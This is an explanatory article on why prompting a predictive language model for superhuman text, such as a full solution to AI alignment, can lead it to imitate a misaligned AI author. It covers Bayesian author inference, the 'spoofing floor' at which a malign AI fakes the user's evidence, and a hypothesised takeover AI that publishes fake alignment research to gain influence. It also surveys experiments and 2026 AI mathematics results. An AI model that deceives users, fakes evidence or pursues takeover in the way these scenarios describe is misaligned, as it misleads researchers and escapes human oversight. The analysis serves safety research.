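# Why Asking a Predictive Model for Superhuman Text Can Make It Imitate a Misaligned AI

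## Language models as predictors of text

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. In 2023 a group of AI safety researchers described a danger in using them for work that no human could do. If a user gives the model the opening of a document that only a superhuman author could finish, the most probable author may be another AI system, and the model may then write what a dangerous AI would write. The argument depends on how these models learn and what they predict.

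### Pretraining and post-training

Before training starts, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then processes books, news articles, code and forum threads. At each position t, it estimates P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of each token in its vocabulary given all the tokens before it. The penalty is −log P for the token that came next. A network that gives this token a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.7, and one that gives it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average penalty, which is lowest when the probabilities match the real frequencies in the text. The penalty has no term for truth or usefulness, so they matter only as far as they help predict the next token.

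Developers call this stage pretraining and the resulting network a base model. Predicting text well requires a great deal of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs the algorithm for long multiplication. The paper's other example is a story about a man whose friend wants a reference for a job that the man secretly wants himself. A plausible next sentence depends on what each of them knows and wants.

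To produce text, the software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the document and runs the model again. A base model used this way continues the document it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions. An early remedy was to place the request inside a longer document. As Marks and colleagues recount, Askell and others in 2021 put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, so that a helpful reply became the most likely continuation. Developers now also use post-training, in which they run the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its parameters so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developers want.

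### Conditioning

Giving a predictor some text, so that it predicts what would follow if that text were real, is called conditioning. The word comes from probability theory:

P(continuation | prompt) = P(prompt followed by continuation) / P(prompt)

The formula gives the share of documents with a given opening that continue in a particular way. For example, a page might be titled "The causes of the First World War". If the byline is "Tom, Year 8", a good predictor favours short sentences, a mention of the assassination in Sarajevo and perhaps a spelling mistake. If the byline names a professor of modern history, long paragraphs about mobilisation timetables, with footnotes, become more likely. Neither byline contains an instruction, but each changes the prediction by changing which documents the opening could belong to.

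In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) tried something similar with text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. They prompted it with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", alignment being the task of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. The model wrote that no single solution exists. They then put "ARC Technical Report" before the same title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research group) and added a heading for an introduction. This time the model wrote that the report presented a full solution, though the passage they print doesn't contain one. These were single samples from a model that had gone through post-training, so they illustrate conditioning but are weak evidence about base models.

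### What the model predicts

Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as predicting observations of the world rather than facts about it. They take this picture from an earlier report by Paul Christiano and others, in which a security camera watches a diamond in a vault and a model predicts what the camera will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The footage looks the same as if the diamond were still in the vault, so even a perfect prediction of the footage would not establish whether the diamond is there.

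A language model's "camera" is its data-collection process, which turns events in the world into training text. People do things and write about them, some of the writing reaches the internet, a crawler copies part of that, and filters discard much of the copy before software splits the rest into tokens. The model predicts these tokens. To do this well, it needs some representation of both the world and the data-collection process. Representing only the author would not be enough, since what people write depends on their surroundings. Hubinger and colleagues expect a good predictor to represent an author's immediate circumstances in some detail and distant events more coarsely.

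In this picture, conditioning has two steps. The predictor first infers which states of the world would most probably have produced the text in the prompt, then predicts what text would come next given those states. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as a way to reason about a predictor's output and do not claim that the network literally contains these steps.

A prompt about a future event can change what the model infers about the present. News that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow is strong evidence that the treasure is in the ground today. The inference also depends on how much the model knows. Hubinger and his co-authors imagine a prompt in which Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might attribute the move to homesickness, but one that knows he grew up there would need another explanation and might infer an earthquake.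 The same prompt can therefore lead a better informed model to a stranger explanation, so a prompt that is safe with one model may not be safe with another.

### A prompt is evidence

A user who types "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" gives the model one observation, that a page with this title exists and is in the data. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional. It doesn't establish, even within the model, that somebody solved the problem. Somebody may have solved it, somebody may wrongly believe they did, or the page may come from a novel. They note that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would work as a serious prompt but also as an April Fools' joke.

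The prompt might also show that the page was still up some days later, that it did not appear on the first of April, that specialists had published detailed reviews of it, and that known researchers had signed statements in its favour. Each of these observations makes it less likely that the page is a joke. But each is also text that somebody could have faked, as is a web address or a date attached to the page. If the observations become too improbable, the most likely explanation may be that somebody made them up to prompt a language model, in which case a faithful predictor might continue with more prompt.

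LawZero's *The Scientist AI* illustrates the difference between a statement about the world and a statement about what somebody said. "Newton has an apple" is true only if Newton has an apple, but "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666" can be true even if he had none. Everything in a language model's prompt is the second kind of statement, even when it is worded as a claim about the world.

### From *Simulators* to a research plan

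Claude Shannon generated text from letter frequencies in 1948, but careful thought about what a very good text predictor would be is much more recent. In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) objected that AI safety researchers had mostly pictured an advanced AI as an agent with a goal, which did not describe GPT models. Such a model can write a smuggler planning a route and, a paragraph later, the border guard who catches him. janus therefore distinguished the simulator, which is the trained network, from the simulacra, which are the characters and processes that appear in its output. The simulator relates to its simulacra as the laws of physics relate to the things that obey them. janus concluded that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, as competently as the model's own power allows, and called this the prediction orthogonality thesis. If this is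 right, the simulator's harmlessness offers little reassurance, because much depends on which agent the prompt selects.

Hubinger and colleagues accepted the thesis and tried to build a plan on it. They wanted to know whether people could get anything both safe and competitive out of a predictor without first learning to read its internal knowledge. They proposed having it predict the most useful things that humans would write. Their running example of a task slightly beyond human level was alignment research. One might condition the model on a researcher starting a project and then ask for the write-up a year later, so that the model has to fill in the year of work between. They expected the same difficulties with any task as hard.

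Most of those difficulties come from wanting work that does not yet exist. One option is to ask for a page from the future, such as a research forum in 2050. It was unclear whether models would treat such a request as a real forecast. When Hubinger and his co-authors showed newspaper articles to text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, it often judged them inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, including articles it had accepted with an earlier date. But the results were erratic, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. The other option is to ask for a page written today. But if nobody alive could do the work, a good predictor will forecast a failed attempt. If the prompt specifies that the attempt succeeded, something very odd must have happened in the world it describes. One possibility, which the paper treats as its major challenge, is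 that a misaligned AI wrote the page.

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, possibly by deceiving them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system as misaligned when its outputs systematically steer decisions towards unintended outcomes. They count an AI's habit of flattering users and confirming their mistaken beliefs as a present-day example.

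### Where the view applies

Few people use a base model directly. Most use assistants that developers have post-trained to speak as an AI, so it is settled who is supposed to be writing before the user types anything. Some of the base model's behaviour survives this training. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue format, the model continued with the file code of a programming notebook instead of a poem, as if the request were a line of text stored in that file.

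Another of their tests supports the opposite conclusion. A user says that a coin flip will decide the assistant's next task, with heads for a harmless exercise about dice and tails for a program to poison a city's water. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's sentence, it gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 variants of the test, its base model typically stayed near even odds. Pure text prediction would not favour the outcome the assistant prefers, so post-training had changed how the model predicts the user's text as well as the assistant's.

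Researchers disagree about how far any model is a pure predictor. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views, from a network with hidden aims of its own that only plays the part of the assistant to a neutral engine that only runs the simulation. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) judges that predictive training has so far produced predictors rather than agents, even at much larger scale, though he puts the chance that pretraining alone leads to catastrophic misalignment at 1 to 5%.

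The 2023 argument therefore applies most directly to base models and to proposals to keep a powerful system as a pure predictor. The most developed of these proposals is Scientist AI, from LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the system's central component would take a statement and return the probability that it is true, rather than continue a document. It would learn from data that records contested claims only as facts about who said what. This removes the direct route to imitation, but the system would still have to explain why somebody wrote a given text, and Bengio stresses in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the reason can be something other than the text being true. Scientist AI is also still a proposal, and Bengio and colleagues state what converting raw text into such records must achieve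 but do not supply an algorithm for it. A pure predictor can also become harmful in some users' hands. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that many people would immediately tell it to predict what an intelligent agent would do in pursuit of some goal.

A predictive model can imitate a misaligned AI even when nobody asks it to. A user who wants work better than any human could produce might write a prompt in which that work seems to exist already. The model continues the document as its most probable author would. If that author is an AI, and AIs capable of such work may be misaligned, the user could receive a guess at what a misaligned AI would write, presented as the solution they wanted. This can happen even if the model has no aims of its own and is not superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model to a human researcher who tries their best to act exactly as a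 malign superintelligence would, and whose advice nobody should follow even though they are only human.

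## Why a request for superhuman text points to an AI author

The next words in a document depend on who is writing it, so a good text predictor needs some estimate of the author, called its author inference. This estimate need not be explicit, and it can be as vague as "a schoolchild" or "someone who knows physics". According to the 2023 argument, a request for work beyond human ability shifts the estimate towards an AI. The argument uses ordinary probability theory, and the same reasoning would apply to any evidence about an author.

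### Bayes' rule for authors

Suppose there are only two kinds of author, humans and AI systems, and let E be the evidence in the prompt, such as a title or signs that the text is very good. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is

P(AI | E) / P(human | E) = [P(AI) / P(human)] × [P(E | AI) / P(E | human)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, the number of AI-written documents the predictor expects for each human-written one before it takes E into account. The second is the likelihood ratio, how many times as often E occurs in AI-written documents as in human-written ones. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(AI | E) equals P(AI) × P(E | AI) / P(E), the same formula holds for humans, and dividing the first by the second cancels P(E).

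Hubinger and colleagues expect both factors to grow. The prior odds rise as AI systems publish more and so supply a larger share of the training data. The likelihood ratio rises as the systems improve, because a very good text becomes more likely to be the work of one. Their example of the second effect is "an exceptionally strong chess game". In 1990, such a game most likely came from exceptional human players. By 2022, the same moves, if strong enough, almost certainly came from an AI. Even if humans still played most of the world's chess, hardly any of their games would have been that strong.

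Chess is a simpler case than most writing because the moves themselves show how good the player is, and a program can measure this. A prompt for written work often contains only a claim of quality, such as the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The likelihood ratio depends on the words in the prompt, and a weak author can easily type that title. The title may therefore barely change the odds that the author is an AI, while a page of correct and original mathematics could change them a great deal.

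### An invented example

Suppose a predictor expects 24% of documents to come from AI systems (all figures in this example are invented). The prior odds of an AI author are then 24 to 76, or about 0.32. If the requested quality is equally common in AI and human documents, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the AI share stays at 24%. If the quality is 1,000 times as common in AI documents, the odds of an AI author rise to about 316 to 1.

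The table gives the AI share for this prior and for a prior of 1%.

| Likelihood ratio | AI share with a 1% prior | AI share with a 24% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 24% |
| 10 | 9% | 76% |
| 100 | 50% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.997% |

Raising the prior from 1% to 24% multiplies the odds by about 31 in every row. For a middling request, with a likelihood ratio of 10, this changes the predicted author from probably human to probably AI. For an extreme request it makes almost no difference, because the predictor already expects an AI author even when the prior is 1%. Removing most AI-written text from the training data would therefore change the predicted author much more for fairly good work than for superhuman work.

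AI systems don't have to produce text of the requested quality often, only more often than humans do. If one AI document in a million reaches that quality and one human document in a billion does, the likelihood ratio is 1,000 in favor of an AI author. If "superhuman" literally means that no human could write the text, the ratio's denominator is zero, and the author can't be human, however small the prior probability of an AI author.

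### Authors that the training data does not contain

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model can imitate a malign superintelligence without having read anything by one, as long as it gives some probability to such an author existing. A predictor trained in 2022 could have seen many games by chess programs, but no solution to alignment by a malign superintelligence. Even so, a good predictor should give a non-zero probability to the hypothesis that a superintelligent AI produced some of its data without anyone noticing, or that one will exist by the date given in the text. Evidence that is more likely if this hypothesis is true than if it is false raises that probability. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that models should begin to predict malign superintelligences before any exist, once the models understand that such an AI is possible and might try to do harm.

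The date of the requested page also matters. The model predicts that more powerful AIs will exist further in the future, so for a later date, a less improbable request is enough to make one of them the most likely author.

Hubinger and his co-authors conclude from this that the method works only where the future was already going to go well, unless users can find conditions that stop the model from predicting a misaligned author. If misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist in the real future, a predictor will seldom imitate one, but that future was fairly safe anyway. If they are likely to exist, the predictor will predict that they write the documents people most want to read.

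### The spoofing floor

A user could try to break the link by describing a world in which nobody could have built a powerful AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a disaster that destroys computer chip factories, a collapse in AI investment, or a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive. The user would supply news reports of the event and ask for the research that followed. But the predictor receives only the reports, and a sufficiently capable AI could have faked them.

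Let s be the predictor's probability that a malign AI able and willing to fake the evidence already exists. Let r be the probability that the evidence would appear if there were no such AI. If the AI would certainly produce the evidence, then by Bayes' rule

P(malign | evidence) = s / (s + (1 − s)r)

Suppose s is one in a million. If r, the probability that the evidence would appear without the AI, is one in 10,000, the probability of a malign AI is about 1%. It rises to 50% if r is one in a million, and to 99% if r is one in 100 million. A more elaborate story about the destruction of the chip industry makes r smaller, so beyond a certain point, called the spoofing floor, extra precautions make a malign author more likely. Conditions are fairly safe when their natural probability is well above s, but as it falls well below s, the model mostly produces the output of the AI they were meant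 to exclude.

Both numbers are the predictor's estimates, which the user may not know. Hubinger and his co-authors imagine a model that understands international politics so well that it gives a major nuclear war a much lower probability than people do. A user who chose such a war as a premise, thinking it only moderately unlikely, would then have chosen a very dangerous premise. The model's estimate of s could also be higher than the user expects, if only because the model is uncertain what other laboratories have built.

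An earlier post, *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* by james.lucassen and evhub (Evan Hubinger) (2022), gives a motive for an AI to publish fake alignment research. An AI that had secretly taken over its world might reason that people in other worlds, where it doesn't exist, will ask a model to predict a world like its own and then use the research they read. Publishing a thousand years of fake research would take very few of its resources and could extend its influence to those other worlds. Few AIs may think this way, but s counts only those that do.

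The same post derives a rule that a user should never condition on an event whose probability is below the odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds that the best alternative plan succeeds. If the first odds are one to a million and the alternative is nine times as likely to succeed as to fail, the limit is nine in a million. At that limit, by the formula above, the chance of a malign author is 10%, the same as the chance that the alternative fails. james.lucassen and evhub warn that anyone working near the limit would need extraordinary confidence in their forecasts. They also warn that an AI could be built during the period the model is asked to predict, so ten years of imagined research might be fine but a thousand would almost certainly not be.

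### How much could such an AI fake?

The formula assumes that the malign AI would almost certainly produce exactly the evidence the user chose. Hubinger and colleagues call this "clearly not fully true" and note that the error is in the user's favour. If the probability is instead p, s becomes ps in the numerator and in the first term of the denominator. With s and r both at one in a million, lowering p from 1 to 1 in 100 reduces the chance of a malign author from 50% to about 1%. A floor still exists, but it is a hundred times lower.

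In a comment on the 2022 post, Adam Jermyn, one of the 2023 authors, proposed that users deliberately lower p by preparing ten equally good conditions and picking one at random, so that the AI could guess correctly at most one time in ten. James Lucassen replied that this is no better than conditioning on "one of these happens". With N mutually exclusive conditions, each of natural probability r, the AI's chance of matching the chosen one is 1/N, so the update towards a malign AI is (1/N)/r, or 1/(Nr). Nr is the natural probability that one of the N conditions occurs, so conditioning on that event gives the same update. In Lucassen's example, four conditions with a natural probability of 1/8 each double the odds of manipulation under either method. Jermyn accepted the point and restated it as advice to use the least specific condition that works, though Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof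 before giving up on randomisation.

The 2023 paper gives another reason to think the danger is smaller than the simple formula implies. A predictor given an astonishingly good piece of alignment research might infer that the whole field is further along than it had estimated, which would make the research less surprising. This mild revision would limit how improbable the evidence could become, and so how strange an explanation the predictor would need.

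### An article that named "an AI writer"

The paper's only demonstration of author inference is a sample from text-davinci-002. Hubinger and colleagues prompted the model with the title "The future of AI" and had it choose the most probable token at each step. It produced a bland article about businesses, lost jobs and the possible misuse of AI, which ended with the line "This article was written by an AI writer." The researchers took this to mean that, by the end, the model assigned most of its probability to an AI author.

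They also listed reasons for caution. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, which might have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI. When they put "This article was written by" directly under the title, the model completed the line with "Sophia". The difference could mean that the model was responding to the style of its own output, or that articles ending with a statement of authorship are mostly written by AIs. They reproduced the sample on the same day, but later attempts gave different text, apparently because the model had changed.

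The sample is now old, and it didn't test the central claim, because nobody had asked for exceptional work and the article was mediocre. If the model did infer an AI author, it probably relied on the topic and style. The sample therefore gives some evidence about the prior probability of an AI author and the recognition of AI prose, but not about any link between quality and AI authorship.

Because a model conditions on its own output, an answer that at first reads like a human researcher's work can become evidence of an AI author halfway through. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a version of this in which the model predicts that it wrote the text itself. Any continuation would then be a correct prediction, because the predicted author would write whatever the model writes. They regard this as mainly a problem of usefulness, which developers have commercial reasons to fix. They see a safety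 problem in the closely related case where a model's own output leads it to predict AI systems in general.

### Whether models infer authors

This argument assumes that a language model updates its beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The model might instead be a large collection of learned associations that predicts familiar text well but doesn't follow Bayes' rule on strange requests. *The Case for Predictive Models*, an essay published about a year after the 2023 paper, defends research on predictors but acknowledges this possibility. Its author expects dangerous capabilities to require some causal understanding of the world, whether or not today's models have it. A critic in the comments thought it useful to ask whether models generalise as if by conditioning, but found it hard to tell which condition a given prompt imposes. The critic also doubted that a safety plan could rely on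 models behaving this way so exactly.

Chess provides some of the better evidence that a predictor can infer an author's ability. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) examined models that predict the next character in the written record of a game. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, could estimate the players' Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. When games began with 20 random moves, the probe classified the players as weak in 99.4% of the games, and the models went on to play badly. The researchers then added a "skill vector" to the network's internal activity, shifting it towards the pattern associated with stronger players. In the randomly opened games, this multiplied the larger model's win rate against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish by 2.6.

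The models could evidently play better than they had been playing. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model predicts weak moves when the players in a game seem weak, which fits the author-inference account. But this inference concerned a player's strength, within a training set whose average rating was 1,690, well below master level. It doesn't establish that evidence of extreme skill would make a model switch from predicting a human player to predicting a machine.

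In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested the effect of the prior. He showed German texts to six open-weight base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) and their post-trained versions, and asked whether a human or an AI had written each text. The prompt stated that about 20% of the texts in the study came from an AI in one condition, and about 80% in another. By Bayes' rule, this change should multiply the odds of an AI author by 16 for every text. The base models multiplied them by only about 1.2 to 4 on average. Five of the six post-trained models overshot, with factors from about 39 to more than 50,000.

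The models shifted in the right direction but by the wrong amount. When Laubrock gave the same information but named the human share first, the post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B shifted only about half as much on a logarithmic scale. He cautions that post-trained models give more extreme odds in general, in response to the texts as well as the stated shares, so part of the overshoot comes from this tendency. Odds of 316 to 1 are therefore what an ideal predictor would give, and a real model's odds may be much higher or lower.

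The experiment also differs from the situation in the 2023 argument. It varied the stated share of AI texts, not their quality, and it asked the models to judge whether texts were human or AI, whereas a model that continues a document only has to write the next word. In the same study, probes separated human from AI texts well even where the models' answers did not, so poor answers don't prove that the network lacks the information.

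### When quality suggests a human

The likelihood ratio can also be below one. If a predictor associates a certain kind of good writing with people, asking for better writing of that kind makes a human author more likely. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) found signs of such an association in literary prose. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each. Thirteen AI models then chose which of two passages better matched the intended style.

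Without labels, the models showed almost no preference, choosing the AI version 49.4% of the time. They chose it 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. This gap of 34.3 percentage points was two and a half times the 13.7-point gap among 556 human participants. Plain labels such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" produced a similar gap, so Queneau's reputation alone doesn't explain the result.

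Haverals and Martin measured how a label changes judgements of quality, whereas author inference means reasoning from quality to the author. By Bayes' rule, if a model assigns good prose a higher probability under a human author than under an AI, good prose should raise the probability it assigns to a human author. The judges in the study were mostly assistants, and judging differs from continuing a text, so the results can only suggest what a base model would do. Still, they cast doubt on a general rule that better text points to an AI author. The effect of asking for quality should depend on the field and on what the model has learned about it, which may be out of date.

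The inferred AI also need not be highly capable. The critic of *The Case for Predictive Models* suspected that models that detect they are AIs may fall back to the level of GPT-3.5. This would make sense for a predictor whose training data contains much text by older systems. Once it inferred an AI author, it would predict competent, generic prose unless the rest of the prompt demanded more. Bland output would disappoint the user but would be much less dangerous than an imitation of a malign superintelligence.

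### Ordinary text, fiction and prompts

Assuming only two kinds of author also leaves out sincere failures and jokes, the most common results of an extravagant request. Hubinger and colleagues propose to rule these out by adding evidence that the work succeeded.

Another invented example shows how this changes the likely author. Suppose 100,000 pages claim to solve alignment. Of these, 90,000 are sincere attempts that fail, 9,989 are fiction or jokes, one is a real solution by humans, and ten are by advanced AIs that either solve the problem or fake a solution well enough to convince experts. The prompt first includes expert endorsements, which one in 100,000 failed attempts and one in 1,000 pages of fiction or jokes would have. It then adds a record of successful follow-up work, which one in 100 of the remaining failures and fictions would have. Assume that the human solution and the AI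 pages always have both.

| Kind of page | Title only | Title and endorsements | Follow-up work as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere attempt that fails | 90,000 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Fiction or joke | 9,989 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Human solution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advanced AI | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AI share of the total | 0.01% | 46% | 90% |

With the title alone, the objection is right and the risk of imitating an advanced AI is negligible, but so is the chance of getting a solution. The added evidence rules out failures and fiction. It doesn't change the ratio of ten AIs to one human, because both would pass the same tests. The user who works hardest to get a real answer therefore runs the greatest risk. If the ratio were reversed, the same evidence would point to a human author, so the likely author depends on how the predictor rates humans and AIs at this particular task.

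The same reasoning makes the spoofing floor less severe than it first appears. The probability r has to include every way the evidence could arise without a malign AI, including novels, hoaxes and pranks as well as real events. Fictional news reports of a destroyed chip industry are much more common than actual destructions of the industry. A predictor might therefore attribute such reports to a novel much more readily than to a superintelligence, and so give the user a story.

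The predictor may also conclude that improbable text is a prompt, since training data now contains many examples of prompts with their outputs. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that users could disguise a prompt, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. Their example is the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a challenge. Anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but finding them is far harder, and a real page from the future might contain such things where a forgery would not. They see more hope in models that recognise a prompt and still predict what would follow if its contents were real. Developers have good reason to want this too, since a model that only extends its users' prompts is of little use. But such a model would again have to infer an author, because treating an extravagant premise as true includes explaining who wrote the page.

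### An experiment nobody has published

The 2023 paper proposes two experiments that could test the central claim directly. In the first, which it lists as an open problem, a model sees an expert and an amateur demonstration of a task and predicts whether a human or an AI produced each. The aim is to find out whether its predictions match the actual strengths of humans and AIs at the task. The second experiment involves telling a model that somebody has built something very advanced, such as molecular nanotechnology, and asking who did it. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published either experiment, or any other test of whether asking for higher quality makes a base model more likely to predict an AI author.

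A convincing version of the experiment would use base models, since post-training affects a model's output about AI authorship, and would compare texts that differ in quality but not in topic, length or style. Otherwise, a model might appear to respond to skill when it is responding to phrases typical of chatbots. The experimenters could measure how the probability of a human or an AI byline changes as quality rises. If the 2023 account is right, the AI byline should become more likely in fields where the model associates the best work with machines, such as chess, and less likely in fields where it associates the best work with people.

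## Fields where the best work already comes from AI

In 2023, a request for the proof of a famous conjecture implied a human author, because no language model had found such a proof. By December 2026, the same request implies an AI author, even if AI systems still write only a small share of all text. This change took about six months in mathematics. The evidence from alignment research is mixed, and people still seem to be better at explaining difficult ideas.

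### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the change to May 2026, when a language model first resolved a somewhat famous problem, a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and is probably longer than all the Lean humans have ever written. Independent mathematicians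 confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

AI systems have also solved many less famous problems. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, according to MathHelm (2026), a forum for discussing AI-generated papers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of those 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not just searching for exceptions to other people's conjectures. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three faulty proofs and repaired another 14.

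*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that much of theoretical computer science had relied on. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Under the hypothesis, every method for solving it needs time that grows exponentially with n. The new algorithm's running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output.

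A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of the VP≠VNP conjecture on the same day. Complexity theorists had long seen it as a warm-up for P≠NP, the claim that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Earlier that month, he had written that old open problems "are dropping like flies" in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), which reports the proof of a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009.

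### What a predictor would infer from a request for a proof

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The best earlier year had four.

These counts give rough odds that a recent solution involved AI. Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year, or at most about half a problem in six months. If mathematicians working without AI had kept up that pace, AI would have had a part in nearly all of the 32 recent solutions, putting the odds at about 60 to 1. At the pace of the best earlier year, humans alone would have solved two of the 32, and the odds would be 15 to 1. This estimate needs no separate prior, because the count covers every solution, whoever found it.

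The estimate depends on the date. A predictor that pooled all the solutions since 1992 would put the odds of an AI author near even, because about as many are by humans as by AI. A prompt dated late 2026 should therefore point to an AI much more strongly than an undated one.

If a prompt gives only a title, such as "A proof of the Hodge conjecture", the paper is still most likely a failed attempt. A user could exclude nearly all failed attempts by adding that the proof comes with a complete Lean certificate, but this also makes an AI author more likely, since AI systems write long Lean proofs far more readily than people do.

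A human author remains possible. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. The draft runs to more than 900 pages, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself says it is far from ready. If the proof is correct, AI's most famous recent achievement in mathematics was also within human reach. A predictor should still expect the next proof of this kind to come from an AI, but it would have less reason to rule out a human author.

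Mathematics also differs from chess because a theorem, as djbinder points out, stays proved, while every strong game of chess is new. Once lecturers have written up the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a request for it will suggest a textbook as the source. Requests to solve open problems are therefore riskier because they most strongly suggest an AI author, and they are also the requests for which users have the most reason to want superhuman help.

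### Papers with both human and AI authors

The odds above are for AI involvement because few of these results come from humans alone or AI alone. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a problem that had been open for decades. Their algorithm finds the cheapest way to connect a network, uses no randomness and runs in time proportional to the network's size. They write, in a passage Aaronson quotes, that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it. Since only their names are on the paper, a reader going by the names would call it human work.

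In other cases, people and AI divided the work differently. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Anthropic's researchers helped only with the presentation of the 3-SAT paper, and the site that hosts it labels it "Primarily AI-generated text". According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training, solved the problem by asking ChatGPT, which used a method no human had thought of. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) used a model to find and check facts but wrote every sentence himself.

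Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, asks who has contributed what when a person chooses the problem, writes hundreds of prompts and selects the final argument, while an AI writes the mathematics. A predictive model has to infer at least two things about such a paper: who wrote the words, because the style of the next sentence mostly depends on that, and who had the ideas, because the content of the next step depends on that. In the spanning-tree paper, the words and the ideas came from different authors. A model could correctly predict that such a paper lists three human authors and still have to predict an AI's reasoning in the text.

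Mixed authorship can also make a document safer if the humans check the AI's work. Khanna and his co-authors verified the argument before publishing it, so an error or a deliberate flaw would have had to get past three experts. Other papers have had no such check. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) warns that an AI can now produce an argument that the person who prompted it can't understand, verify or take responsibility for. A predictor trained on both kinds of paper could imitate either when asked for text "written by a human with AI help", because that description fits both.

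### Alignment research

The evidence is mixed in alignment research, the 2023 paper's running example. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods reduced these faults more than ideas from 28 experienced researchers did.

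Models do worse at judging which research is promising. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs labelled by experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so it may have been barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Newer models have not clearly improved. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Wang (2026) reran the test and found two of them near chance and a third below it.

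The two results are compatible because an agent that can measure a fault can try many methods and keep whichever works, without needing good judgement beforehand. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, similarly expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test".

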